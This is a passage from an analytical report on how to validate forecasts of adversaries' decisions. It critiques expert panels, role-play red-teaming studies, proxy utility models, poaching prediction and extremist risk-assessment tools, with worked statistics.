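| Water dispute | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| Nurses' dispute | 33% | 68% | 73% |
| Average | 28% | 29% | 32% |

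The experts beat chance by four percentage points, which could easily be luck (p = 0.30). Before some of their talks, Green and Armstrong had asked the audience to predict the results. Respondents expected experts to be right 45% of the time and novices 30%, which was close to the novices' actual score. Forecasts from experts with less than five years of experience were correct 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with five years or more. The conditions should have favoured the experts, who could take as long as they liked, consult other people and skip conflicts, while the student novices had to forecast every conflict they received.

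The two groups also tended to do badly on the same conflicts, and their success rates across all eight correlate at about 0.8. Both did worse than guessing on the artists' protest and the telecoms takeover, so they presumably shared a mistaken idea of how the parties would behave. A predictor built on that idea would have agreed with both groups.

The data are a little too thin to support Green and Armstrong's conclusion that nobody should use expert judgement to predict decisions in conflicts. With 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because there were only eight conflicts. An expert advantage of more than ten points would be compatible with these results. Because the conflicts were disguised, specialists also could not use any knowledge missing from the short descriptions, such as what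 an analyst learns about an armed group's leaders by following it for ten years. The experiment is still a fair test of people who judge from a written scenario, as expert panels do when they validate a predictor.

In a follow-up, Green (2017) tested whether the choice of conflicts had put game theorists at a disadvantage. He added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists preferred, for a total of eight. The 23 game theorists were right in 31% of their forecasts, and students using their own judgement were right in 32%. This suggests that approval from a panel of game theorists is weak evidence that an attacker-defender game predicts real decisions.

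Asking experts to imagine themselves in the adversary's position does not seem to make their predictions more accurate. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this on nine conflicts and found no improvement, although novices who acted out the conflicts in groups did much better. The experts were 27 naval postgraduate students, a modest standard of expertise.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found similar results in political forecasting. He studied hundreds of experts who made thousands of forecasts over many years, and they were frequently wrong. He suggested that keen readers of the *New York Times* could forecast politics about as well as specialists. *Experts who don't know they don't know*, a comment on Green and Armstrong's paper, connects Tetlock's work with Armstrong's much earlier finding that beyond a minimal level, more expertise doesn't improve accuracy.

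If accuracy levels off at a modest amount of knowledge, the choice of novices affects the result. First-year students may not have reached that level, but an engineer who reads the news may have. A validator who can afford two comparison groups should recruit both beginners and well-informed people from outside the field. If the experts beat only the beginners, the benchmark contains general knowledge that a cheaper panel of outsiders could have supplied.

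A language model can serve as another comparison group because it can rate the same scenarios at almost no cost. But its training data probably covers famous cases, so a good score may reflect memory. Green and Armstrong faced the same problem with human participants in a side experiment and excluded four who claimed to recognise a conflict. The validator can't rely on a model to report that it recognises a case, and so needs cases that are newer than the model's training data or have never been public.

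### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Some experts may be better than the panel as a whole, and the validator can try to find them with questions whose answers are known. The best-known procedure is Roger Cooke's "classical model". Each expert answers test questions about quantities by giving three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The expert's weight is the product of a calibration score, which measures whether the true answers fall below each value about as often as the expert predicted, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

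With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest value. Suppose expert A's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, while expert B, who is overconfident, has 6, 4, 5 and 5. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. By the usual chi-squared approximation, it is about 0.97 for A and 0.00001 for B. Even if B's ranges are narrower, that could not make up for such a low score, so the panel's combined answer would be essentially A's.

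The method needs test questions that resemble the real ones, and these are hard to find for adversaries. Knowing how many thefts of trade secrets reached the courts last year is a different skill from predicting whom an organisation should worry about next. Years of experience cannot replace test questions, as Green and Armstrong's comparison of more and less experienced experts shows.

Experts can also score well on a short test by luck. Suppose 20 experts answer ten questions about past conflicts by guessing, each with a 28% chance of being right on any question. The chance that at least one of them gets half or more of the questions right is about 92%. Picking that person as the benchmark would not improve on the original panel. The validator can guard against this by choosing the weights with one set of questions and checking the weighted panel on another, which doubles the number of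 known outcomes required.

### Splitting the adversary's decision into parts

Another remedy is to ask about the parts of an adversary's decision and calculate from the answers how likely he is to act, rather than asking for that likelihood directly. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, tested this with 96 members of the public in Spain, whom they paid according to how well they forecast. The "adversaries" were public figures. One question was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days.

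Participants first estimated the probability of the action directly. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act, and the chance that the action would really succeed. For example, a participant might think that the person needs a 60% chance of success but has only a 40% chance. Finally, participants answered the first question again. The researchers combined the two middle answers using four rules.

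| Rule | How it works | Forecast that the person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict expected utility | He acts if the chance of success exceeds the threshold | 0% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | The same, but the forecaster is unsure of both numbers (here by 20 points) | 16% |
| Proportional choice | The chance of success divided by the sum of the two numbers | 40% |
| Logit choice | The same, after applying the exponential function to both numbers | 45% |

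So the same two answers can lead to forecasts from 0% to 45%, and the validator has to choose a rule before seeing the outcomes.

Gomez and colleagues judged the forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the person acted, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Three of the four rules did better than the participants' direct forecasts, and strict expected utility did worse. But under every rule, about half of the scores were worse than 0.25. A score worse than 0.25 means the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, so the rules favoured the wrong outcome about as often as random guessing would.

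A rule can improve the scores without putting more forecasts on the correct side of 50%, simply by making them more cautious. With probabilities as inputs, the logit rule can never give a forecast below 27% or above 73%, so its worst possible score is 0.53, while a confident direct forecast can score 1 if it is wrong. The researchers note that the adversarial risk analysis rule also moved less knowledgeable participants towards 50%. The rules seemed to help the weaker forecasters and harm the best ones, as hedging would. A useful control would move the direct forecasts towards 50% by the same amount, without any decomposition. If their scores improved equally, the questions about the adversary's decision would have contributed nothing.

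Two other results are more encouraging. About 30% of participants changed their direct forecast after answering the questions about the parts, and their scores improved by 0.05 on average. Gomez and colleagues also averaged the calculated forecasts of the participants whose answers were consistent on all three questions, a little over a third. This average scored 0.194, about the same as a forecaster who always gave a 56% probability to the outcome that occurred. Averaging tends to improve any group's forecasts, so the fair comparison is with the average of the calculated forecasts from all 96 participants, which they do not report.

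All these scores rest on three events, and none of the participants had to predict someone who was hiding his intentions. The experiment is a reason to ask experts about an adversary's threshold for acting and chance of success before asking for a forecast, since this takes about ten minutes a question and may expose contradictions. Almost two-thirds of the participants contradicted themselves at least once, for example by forecasting that someone would probably act even though they put his chance of success below the minimum he would accept.

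## Using people to play the adversary

In role-play, participants receive the adversary's goals and information and make his choices themselves, whereas members of an expert panel give opinions about what he would do. The validator then scores the predictor on how well it forecast the participants' choices. Participants don't need a theory of how terrorists or hackers think, which may be an advantage. Green and Armstrong found that novices who acted out conflicts predicted the decisions much better than experts who only imagined themselves in the parties' positions.

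Role-play works well for testing predictions about which target or method an attacker will choose. It cannot test a score that predicts which employees will become spies, because the organiser has told every player to act as a spy.

### Scoring the predictor

Suppose a game-theoretic model predicts that 60% of attackers will choose target A, 30% B and 10% C, but 45 of 100 players choose A, 35 B and 20 C. The model ranks the targets correctly, but its probabilities are no better than the simplest baseline, a forecast of equal thirds. To match the players, 15 of every 100 choices predicted by the model would have to move to another target, compared with about 13 for equal thirds.

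Disagreement among players also limits the model's score, much as disagreement among experts does. If A is the most common choice and 45% of players choose it, a model that has no information about individual players cannot guess a player's choice correctly more than 45% of the time.

### Designing the exercise

Who should play depends on the adversary. Romyn, then a doctoral student in psychology, argues that lay people are more valid stand-ins for terrorists than experts, because most terrorists have very limited experience. He adds that lay players reveal the most likely way of planning an attack rather than the best way, so publishing the results is less risky. His argument is weaker for skilled adversaries, such as state hackers, and for any threat in which a few competent people do most of the damage. Language models can also play the adversary, but this is a kind of simulation and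 has its own problems.

Players need a profile of the adversary and the information he would have. If the predictor assumes an attacker who knows about two layers of defence, the players should know about the same two layers. Otherwise the forecast may be wrong only because the players were briefed differently. A disguised setting keeps dangerous information out of the study, but it removes much of the moral weight of the decision.

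Paying players by results gives them a reason to think carefully, but it also encourages them to maximise a payoff, which is what most game-theoretic models assume attackers do. These models may therefore fit paid players better than real attackers.

A predictor who makes claims about causes needs random assignment. In *Mock terrorists decisions’ concerning use of the internet for target selection*, Romyn and Kebbell (2018) asked 147 undergraduates to research five locations online and rank them as targets. Students tended to prefer the locations they had read more about, though the correlation was moderate. Romyn and Kebbell suggest that changing the public information about a place could make an attack on it less likely. But students may have read more about places they already favoured. To find out, the researchers would have had to randomly assign the information each student saw.

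The number of players a study needs depends on the claim it tests. With 100 independent players, the margin of error on the share choosing a target is about ten percentage points, and with 400 it is about five. Comparing two versions of a defence takes more players. A study needs about 230 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 53% in the share who change their plans. If people plan in teams, each team counts as one observation, so 60 players in teams of five provide 12 observations.

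The validator also has to turn what players do into data. This is easy when players choose from a menu, but a menu excludes anything the designer didn't think of. If players write their own plans instead, somebody must sort the plans into categories. The validator should fix those categories before the exercise and have two people code the plans independently, without knowing which profile or information each player received.

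### Trained and untrained planners

In an earlier experiment, Romyn and Kebbell asked 90 people, 43 of them with military training, to play terrorists planning an attack on a major city. The players put a list of planning tasks in a consistent order, and military training made no difference to that order.

One explanation is that training does not affect how people plan, in which case civilians can stand in for trained attackers. Another is that the task was too simple for training to matter. For example, the players consistently ranked identifying a target first, which takes little military training. Military training may also be the wrong kind of expertise. Finally, the study may have missed a real difference because the groups were small. A comparison of 43 people with 47 fails to detect a fairly large difference of 0.6 standard deviations about one time in five.

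If trained players make the same choices as everybody else, a validator can narrow down the explanation by including a check task on which training should help, such as estimating how long a journey on foot would take. If the trained players do better on the check task, expertise probably matters little for those choices. If they do no better, the exercise provides no evidence about whether expertise matters.

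Romyn and Kebbell also recruited 15 people with counter-terrorism training to predict what the players would do. This is the most interesting part of the design for validation, because these 15 people take the place of the predictor. The study's abstract describes the players' consistency but gives no score for the forecasts. To interpret such a score, a validator would need to know how well one player's ranking predicts another's. If, for example, players' rankings correlate with each other at 0.8 and the trained group's forecasts correlate with them at 0.7, asking one more player would have predicted the rankings better than asking the trained group.

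### Changing what the players know

Role-play is useful for testing claims about countermeasures because players can face a defence that has never existed. In *DESSRT* (distributed, empirical, systematic and scalable red teaming), Behlendorf and Ackerman (2023) had 143 university students plan a simulated attack on aviation in an eight-hour exercise. They randomly gave each student one of three adversary profiles based on historical cases. After the students had made their plans, the researchers gave each student one of three pieces of information about computed tomography scanners, also chosen at random, and asked whether they would change anything.

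Just over half of the students (53%) changed at least one tactic, and 27 changed their target. Of those 27, 18 said the information about scanners had some effect on their decision. The other nine apparently had other reasons, which suggests that some people revise a plan just because they are asked to. The 53% therefore doesn't measure the effect of the scanner information alone. A comparison group given irrelevant news would help separate that effect from the effect of being asked. If 40% of that group also changed a tactic, the scanner information would account for only 13 percentage points.

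The profiles significantly affected how students planned to evade security, but not their choice of weapons. Students with different profiles were also equally likely to change tactics. However, with about 48 students per profile, a gap of less than about 20 points between two profiles would not usually be significant, so the study could have missed a real difference.

*On the Disclosure of Defensive Posture* (Hunt, Guney and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample and a much simpler task. Its 975 participants chose whether to attack one of two targets, or neither, after an announcement about which targets had new security measures. *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* (Richter, 2025) reports that the task was disguised as a game in which the players were pirates seeking treasure on two beaches and the defender was a queen whose announcements might be false. The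 players had incentives, and in each round they reported where they believed the defences were before choosing.

When players knew that the queen valued one beach much more than the other, they believed more strongly that she had protected the valuable one, even when she announced that only the other beach had extra security. A predictor that assumes attackers take announcements at face value would fail this test. Players who believed that both beaches had defences were more likely to call off the attack, whether or not they were right.

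Recording players' beliefs as well as their choices helps the validator find a predictor's faults. If a model predicts the beliefs correctly but not the choices, it may be right about how attackers interpret announcements but wrong about what they want. The Behlendorf and Ackerman exercise gives more detail about planning, but the pirate game can separate these two parts of a decision.

### Comparing players with the historical record

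Neither experiment can show whether real attackers would choose as the players did. CAOE's *Validating Adaptive Behavior Models of Adversaries for Risk Assessment* describes a project meant to address this by comparing several types of red teaming with a game-theoretic model and with historical ground truth. Behlendorf leads the project with Ackerman and Jun Zhuang, one of the editors who wrote in 2016 that few if any adversary models had been validated.

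The comparison could work as follows, with invented numbers.

| | Target A | Target B | Target C | Choices to move to match past attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past attackers | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Players | 45% | 35% | 20% | 5 in 100 |
| Game-theoretic model | 70% | 25% | 5% | 20 in 100 |

Since the players match the record well, the validator might use their choices to judge the model's predictions about a new situation, such as a scanner that no attacker has yet faced. But the players' profiles must not draw on the same attacks as the historical record, or the players may just reproduce what they read. The validator also needs evidence that players who match attackers in familiar situations will match them in new ones. One way to get it is to test the players on a past change in defences whose effects are on record but unknown to them.

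The project does not appear to have published this comparison, which would be the most important test of role-play as a validation method. On its page, CAOE credits the research with a new validation method and with guidance for the organisations that use the models, but it reports no results. Ackerman (2023) lists a framework report delivered to the sponsor in 2021, grants of about $940,000 over four years, and a paper comparing risk models, human simulation and ground truth that was still "in preparation". A publication list by Hunt (2025), who co-wrote the framework report, contains no such paper, but this is weak evidence because Hunt was not an author of the planned paper.

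### Professional attackers on simulated networks

Computer attacks are easier than bombings to study with role-play, because the players can carry out the attack instead of describing it. Penetration testers also do similar work for a living. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues had more than 130 of them attack a network over two days. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants about deception, so they could distinguish the effect of the decoys from the effect of suspicion.

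*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers. Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking their own isolated copy of the same simulated company network, which had about 40 machines. The researchers recorded keystrokes and network traffic, and regularly asked participants which techniques they had intended to use and which they had actually used. In the first and third experiments, the network contained features designed to provoke biases, such as persisting with a failing approach because of the effort already spent. The second experiment, the control, had no such features.

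Because the control and the final treatment involved different people, a researcher could mistake differences between the groups for effects of the treatment. Another study for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, avoids this by giving each participant both control and treatment versions of similar tasks, in an order that varies between groups. The varied order matters because participants learn as they play. *Red Team Methodology* notes that red teams carry knowledge from one assessment into the next, which is usually welcome but can obscure the answer to the question being studied.

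In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 33 participants in the second and third experiments. A language model sorted an intrusion detector's alerts into 11 categories of technique, giving 1,964 recorded uses. They report that scores on four psychological scales, including reflective thinking and willingness to take risks, predicted which techniques people used, while expertise did not (p = 0.58). They suggest that how people think may influence their choice of technique more than training does.

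The data do not support that comparison, because the analysis estimates a separate effect of each psychological scale on each technique, but only one effect of expertise across all techniques. The expertise estimate therefore shows whether experts did more overall, not whether they did different things. If experts averaged 40 network scans and 10 moves between machines, and other participants averaged 10 and 40, both groups would total 50. The estimated effect of expertise would then be about zero, even though the groups used opposite tactics.

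The participants were also all at least semi-expert, as Kim and colleagues point out, so the study cannot show how a beginner would behave. An intrusion detector records only what it detects, so a careful expert may leave fewer traces in its logs than a clumsy one who did the same things.

The psychological findings are also weaker than they look. The variance of the counts was about 3.6 times what the statistical model assumes. Kim and colleagues write that this makes some of their tests more conservative, but it ordinarily makes tests less conservative, because the model's standard errors are too small. A rough correction multiplies them by √3.64, or about 1.9. After that, none of the 12 reported links between a scale and a particular technique is significant at the 5% level, though two of the four scales still have a significant overall relationship with technique use. A validator should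 not use these links to predict attack paths until someone has replicated them with new participants.

### From players to real adversaries

Players may attribute their own beliefs and thinking to the adversary and do what they would do themselves, which red-teamers call mirror-imaging. In a collection of red-teaming practices, the University at Albany reports that practitioners universally accept the advice to avoid mirror-imaging, although the literature contains no direct empirical tests.

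A validator can easily test whether a profile affects players' choices by telling some players to follow it and others to pursue the same goal as themselves. If both groups make the same choices, the profile has no effect, and the validator is testing the predictor against students rather than adversaries. Behlendorf and Ackerman's results suggest that profiles affected how students evaded security but had no detectable effect on the weapons they chose. Even a profile that changes behaviour may only lead players to act out their stereotype of a terrorist.

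Other differences are harder to remove with a better briefing, such as the fact that an attacker may give up years of his life and a player only an afternoon or two. *Empirical evidence for terrorist targeting frameworks*, from the UK security research centre CREST, describes an attempt to test a list of features that supposedly make targets attractive, using 184 British and Northern Irish cases. Many of the features fit poorly with the Northern Irish cases, which made up most of the total, and the list did somewhat better on the 22 from Great Britain. Because the researchers had to infer offenders' motives after the event, they have turned to a red-team study with the UK's National Counter Terrorism Security Office.

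Role-play will help make up for the missing records of how people make decisions. CREST's other concerns are that people who act on sacred values follow rules instead of weighing costs and benefits, that fear can stop an attacker on the way, and that plans can change at the last minute. Role-play will help less with these because a student choosing from a list experiences none of them.

The players' lack of fear and ideology would matter less if the models included these motives, because comparing the two would then expose the difference. But Mass Transit's *Research Points to Improved Terrorist Prediction Models* (2015) reports a study by Sumitra Sri Bhashyam and Gilberto Montibeller, which found that counter-terrorism models do not reflect well the emotions behind terrorists' decisions. If both the model and the players lack fear and ideology, they can agree closely and both be wrong. For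 example, online participants made choices generally consistent with Kapadia and colleagues' game, but neither they nor the game's imaginary attacker had any reason to be afraid.

The motives that players lack can bias the results in either direction. Suppose guards reduce the share of players who attack from 60% to 30%. Guards might deter real attackers more, because real attackers face prison or death rather than a smaller payment. But guards might have less effect on attackers who want to die for a cause. Role-play is more reliable for comparing two defences that involve about the same danger, since fear should then affect both choices similarly.

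Behlendorf and Ackerman call their students a convenience sample, and nobody can draw a random sample of terrorists to compare them with. The results may therefore depend on who plays. Repeating an exercise with students, older adults and former soldiers would test this. Similar results would rule out some explanations, such as the students' age, but they would not show how hostile intent affects the results, because none of the three groups has it.

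Professional skill does not guarantee realism either. *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*, by the security company Expel, compares red-team incidents in cloud systems with incidents caused by real attackers. The professionals did not behave like the attackers they were supposed to represent. Gaining entry and obtaining higher privileges stood out in the red teams' activity. The data come from one vendor and include only activity that its staff noticed, and red teams may have instructions that criminals don't. Still, role-play studies usually lack such a direct comparison.

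## Testing the method where outcomes can be observed

A validator can test a modelling method on people whose priorities or actions are easier to observe, then argue that it will also work on the intended adversary. Members of a protest group may explain their priorities to researchers, which terrorists rarely do, and poachers leave snares that rangers can count. Activists and poachers also make their own decisions for their own reasons, unlike role-players.

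The argument is that if analysts can infer the priorities of a protest group, such as animal rights activists, from its publications, they can do the same for a terrorist group, even if the two groups' priorities differ. Because the method infers a group's priorities, each group is a single observation, however many questions its members answer. If the method identified the preferred option of 14 groups out of 20, its success rate on similar groups could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

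### What has to be alike

A result carries over only if the observable group and the adversary are alike in the ways that affect the method's accuracy.

| What must be alike | How the argument fails otherwise |
|---|---|
| Motives | A model that assumes people want income may predict poachers well and fail on attackers who expect to die |
| Information | Analysts can read what a protest group publishes, while a terrorist group may hide its aims or lie about them |
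| Adaptation | Poachers return often and learn where patrols go, while a bomber may act only once |
| How cases enter the record | Rangers find snares where they patrol and police find plots through informants, so the two records omit different cases |

A method's failures on an observable group are more likely than its successes to recur on a secretive one. If analysts can't work out the priorities of a group that publishes them, they are unlikely to do better with one that conceals them, so testing on an observable group is an easy way to reject a method. Supporting a method takes more work. If the main doubt is about secrecy, for example, the validator can compare the method's accuracy on an open group with its accuracy on a secretive one.

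### Activists' priorities from outside and inside

John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, tested whether an outsider can reconstruct a group's values from public material. They chose two animal rights groups that use civil disobedience. For each group, a research assistant read its publications and websites without contacting anyone in it, and then answered questions as the group's proxy. The answers went into a multi-attribute utility model, which scores each option by adding up how well it serves each objective:

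utility = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ

Each *u* measures how well the option serves one objective, and each *w* is that objective's share of the total weight. A member of the group then gave their own answers, and the researchers compared the two models.

In the first study, the member built a model from scratch with one of the researchers. This model and the proxy's shared four campaign options, and their utilities for those options correlated at 0.81. In the second study, the member of the other group used the proxy's seven options, objectives and scores, and supplied only weights and attitudes to risk. The utilities correlated at 0.58, and both models ranked a campaign against Antarctic whaling first.

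John and Rosoff describe this as moderate to strong convergent validity, but correlations over four and seven options are very imprecise. An approximate 95% interval can be calculated by converting the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3). For the first study, *z* is 1.13 and the standard error is 1, so the interval for *z* is −0.83 to 3.09, which converts back to a correlation between −0.68 and 0.996. For the second study, the correlation's interval is −0.31 to 0.93. Both results are compatible with anything from some disagreement to almost perfect agreement. With a correlation of 0.58, the interval would exclude zero only if there were at least 12 options. The formula also assumes that the options are a random sample, which a list of a group's campaigns is not.

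The second study's agreement on the top option is only slightly more impressive, because two unrelated rankings of seven options would put the same option first one time in seven by chance.

Utilities calculated from the same scores also tend to agree when the weights are positive, even if the weights themselves are unrelated. Suppose the seven options' scores on each of the proxy's eleven measures are unrelated to their scores on the others, and two people divide their weight among the measures at random. The expected correlation between their utilities is roughly Σ*wv* / √(Σ*w*² × Σ*v*²), where *w* and *v* are the two sets of weights. With eleven measures, Σ*wv* averages 1/11 and each sum of squares averages 1/6, which gives 6/11, or about 0.55. On these assumptions, the observed correlation of 0.58 is barely higher than we would expect from two people with unrelated priorities. Sharing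 the scores does not inflate the correlation between the weights themselves, which was 0.59, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.88.

The first study avoided built-in agreement, but its correlation covers only the options that both models included. The member's favourite, demonstrations, was not among them, although the proxy had listed something similar, publicity stunts. A correlation over shared options therefore cannot show whether a proxy has missed the attacker's favourite option.

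The most useful finding is that the proxy underestimated the importance of media attention. Media attention had the largest weight in both models of the first group, but the proxy gave it 18% and the member gave it 41%. A gap of that size can reverse a prediction. Suppose a stunt scores 90 for media attention and 30 for everything else, while a campaign aimed at companies scores 20 for media attention and 60 for everything else. With the proxy's weight, the campaign gets the higher total, 53 to 41. With the member's weight, the stunt does, 55 to 44.

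Part of the gap may arise because the proxy listed ten objectives and the member six, so an equal share would be 10% in the proxy's model and 17% in the member's. The proxy gave media attention 1.8 times an equal share, and the member gave it about 2.5 times. But in the second study, where both used the same list, the member again put much more weight on media attention than the proxy did.

John and Rosoff suggest that politically active groups don't openly state their wish for publicity. Both members insisted that their groups sought media attention for its own sake, whereas the groups' published materials concentrated on their core missions. An analyst who models a terrorist group from its statements may therefore underestimate how much it values publicity. As a precaution, the analyst can raise the weight on publicity and see whether the recommended defence changes. In the example above,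 the prediction flips once the weight passes 30%.

One member may not be typical of a group, and John and Rosoff acknowledge that they can't tell whether the proxy or the member was closer to the group as a whole. Interviewing several members would show how closely any proxy could match them. A stronger test would compare the proxy's predictions with the campaigns the group runs over the next year. That would be evidence of criterion validity, which is fairly easy to get for a protest group.

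### Predicting where poachers strike

Poachers choose where to strike while trying to avoid capture. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* compares ways of predicting those choices on its Ugandan records, which come from Queen Elizabeth National Park. The best-known formula, SUQR (short for "subjective utility quantal response"), assumes that poachers usually prefer better targets but don't always choose the best one. The probability that a poacher chooses area *i* is

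*q*ᵢ = exp(*wx*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*wx*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢ is the chance that a patrol covers the area, *c*ᵢ is how attractive the area is otherwise, and *w* measures how strongly patrols put poachers off. Suppose three areas are equally attractive, patrols cover them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and *w* is −4. The formula then sends 15% of poachers to the first area, 34% to the second and 51% to the third.

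SUQR is rigid because adding ten percentage points of patrol coverage to an area always reduces the odds of a poacher choosing it over another area by the same factor, whether coverage starts at zero or at 80%. The paper introduces a more flexible model that assumes only that similar patrol plans get similar responses. Experiments with human players had already supported models of imperfectly rational attackers, and SUQR had led to several working applications, but the flexible model predicted poaching in the Ugandan data better than SUQR and the other existing approaches.

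The models might rank differently with fewer records than the full Ugandan data contain. The paper gives an upper limit on the number of records needed to guarantee a given accuracy. If the permitted error is 0.1, going from 10 areas to 20 roughly doubles the limit for SUQR but multiplies the limit for the flexible model by about 10²⁶. These are worst-case guarantees, and the flexible model evidently needed far fewer records in practice. Still, a simple formula is less likely to overfit a short record, meaning to fit its noise. A validator applying the result to an adversary with 20 recorded attacks should therefore also compare the models on random samples of 20 poaching records.

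Undetected snares distort both the training data and the test. Suppose a park has 100 lightly patrolled areas, 40 with snares, and 100 heavily patrolled areas, 20 with snares. Rangers find the snares in 8 of the 40 affected areas they patrol lightly (20%) and in 16 of the 20 they patrol heavily (80%).

| | Areas with snares | Areas where rangers find snares |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly patrolled | 40 | 8 |
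| Heavily patrolled | 20 | 16 |

Heavily patrolled areas appear twice as dangerous as less patrolled areas in the records, although they are actually half as dangerous. A model fitted to these records would predict that patrols attract poachers, and rangers following its predictions would return to the places they already visit.

Measuring precision against the same records would also rank a worse predictor above a perfect one. A perfect predictor flags all 60 areas with snares, but rangers have confirmed snares in only 24 of them, so its recorded precision is 40%. A predictor that flags only the 20 affected areas under heavy patrol has a recorded precision of 80%, even though it misses two-thirds of the affected areas.

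A field test can avoid much of this problem by sending rangers to places they have rarely visited. The validator might select 40 areas that the predictor rates as high risk and 40 that it rates as low risk, and have rangers search them all equally hard without knowing which are which. If they find snares in 12 of the high-risk areas and 3 of the low-risk ones, the ratio is four to one. Even if the rangers miss half of the affected areas in both groups, the true numbers would be about 24 and 6, which is the same ratio. The test is therefore better for checking how the predictor ranks areas than for measuring how much poaching there is. The comparison fails if snares are harder to find in one group, for instance because the high-risk areas have denser forest. Searching only high-risk areas would not be enough, because finding snares there might just mean that snares are common everywhere.

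### Known groups and the VERA-2R

The usual way to validate tools for assessing individuals is a known-groups study, which compares recorded offenders with other people. It assumes that whatever separates the two groups will also separate future offenders from the other people practitioners assess.

*Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment* (Belton and Cherney, 2024) tests the VERA-2R, which Australian authorities use in cases that can lead to detention after a sentence has ended. The assessor rates 34 factors, such as grievances, contacts and protective influences, and then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high, without a prescribed total score. Belton and Cherney each completed the official training and separately assessed 50 extremists from a database of public sources. Thirty-seven were classed as violent, including people who had only planned or prepared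 an attack, and 13 as non-violent.

The two assessors agreed well on overall risk, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement). In the accuracy tests, a moderate rating counted as low risk.

| | Violent | Non-violent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 21 | 4 |
| Rated low risk | 16 | 9 |

The ratings correctly classified 57% of the 37 violent people (the sensitivity) and 69% of the 13 non-violent people (the specificity). Because the specificity is based on only 13 people, it could be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a violent person gets a higher rating than a non-violent one (with ties counting half), was 0.63. Its 95% interval ran from 0.455 to 0.805, which includes the 0.5 expected from a coin toss. Overall, the ratings put 30 of the 50 people in the right category, while calling everyone violent would have been right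 for 37.

Precision was 84%. Belton and Cherney note that this was largely because most of the sample was violent. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, precision falls as violence becomes rarer.

| Share who are or become violent | Precision of a high rating |
|---|---|
| 74% (this sample) | 84% |
| 50% (a sample half made up of attackers) | 65% |
| 3% | 5% |

The last row uses the approximate reoffending rate that Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues give for violent extremists. In a group of 1,000 released prisoners with that rate, the tool would label about 316 as high risk, and 17 of those would reoffend. It would label 13 of the group's 30 reoffenders as low risk.

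The choice of comparison group affects sensitivity and specificity too. All 50 extremists were committed to an ideology that justifies violence. That factor would separate them almost perfectly from the general public, but it can't separate violent extremists from other extremists, which is what a prison officer needs to do because everyone on the officer's list is already an extremist. Tip-line staff receive reports about ordinary people, so they need to distinguish extremists from the general public, and to do that they have to know how common the warning signs are among the public. Clemmow's *The Base Rate Study* surveyed 2,108 members of the public about risk indicators and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists.

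The study also tried the unmatched count technique, which is meant to keep embarrassment from affecting people's answers. Respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones, and only some respondents get a list that includes the sensitive statement. If the average count is 2.3 with that statement and 2.1 without it, the statement applies to about 20% of people.

Findings about individual risk factors can differ between known-groups studies. *More alike than unlike* (Stefanska and Carter, 2026) compared violent and non-violent extremist offenders among 163 men in prisons in England and Wales, using reports from another assessment tool, the ERG22+. The violent offenders more often had a history of violence. But in Belton and Cherney's Australian sample, the VERA-2R recorded violent criminal history for 78% of the violent group and 77% of the non-violent group. The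 Australian sample may be too small to show a difference, or prison files may contain information that public sources omit. A validator who chose risk factors from one country's study would need to test them again in the other country.

### The TRAP-18 and its high correlation

The TRAP-18 has a more impressive result, the pooled correlation of 0.62 that Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues calculated from four studies. Their conversion to correlations assumes that half the people in each sample are attackers. If *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations and *p* is the share of attackers, then

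*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

The last term is 4 when *p* is 50% and about 34 when *p* is 3%, so the same difference in scores produces a much smaller correlation at 3%.

| Sample | Correlation if half are attackers | Correlation if 3% are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Islamist extremists | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 58 far-right extremists | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 44 homeless people with severe mental illness | 0.82 | 0.44 |
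| 56 people with various ideologies | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Pooled | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The separation between the groups is the same in both columns. A pooled *d* of about 1.6 would be large if it held up in practice. But if scores in both groups were bell-shaped with equal spread, a threshold that caught 80% of future attackers would also flag about 23% of everyone else. If attackers made up 3% of those scored, roughly one flag in ten would be correct.

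There are reasons to expect a smaller *d* in practice. The highest correlation comes from a study with only two attackers, both of whom scored above the other 42 people. Without that study, the pooled correlation falls to 0.53. The reviewers suspect sampling bias or overfitting because 0.62 is well above the figures for established tools, such as about 0.38 for the Static-99R, which assesses sexual offenders. They also cite research showing that developers tend to report better results for their own tools than independent evaluators do. The TRAP-18's lead developer wrote or co-wrote most of its validation studies.

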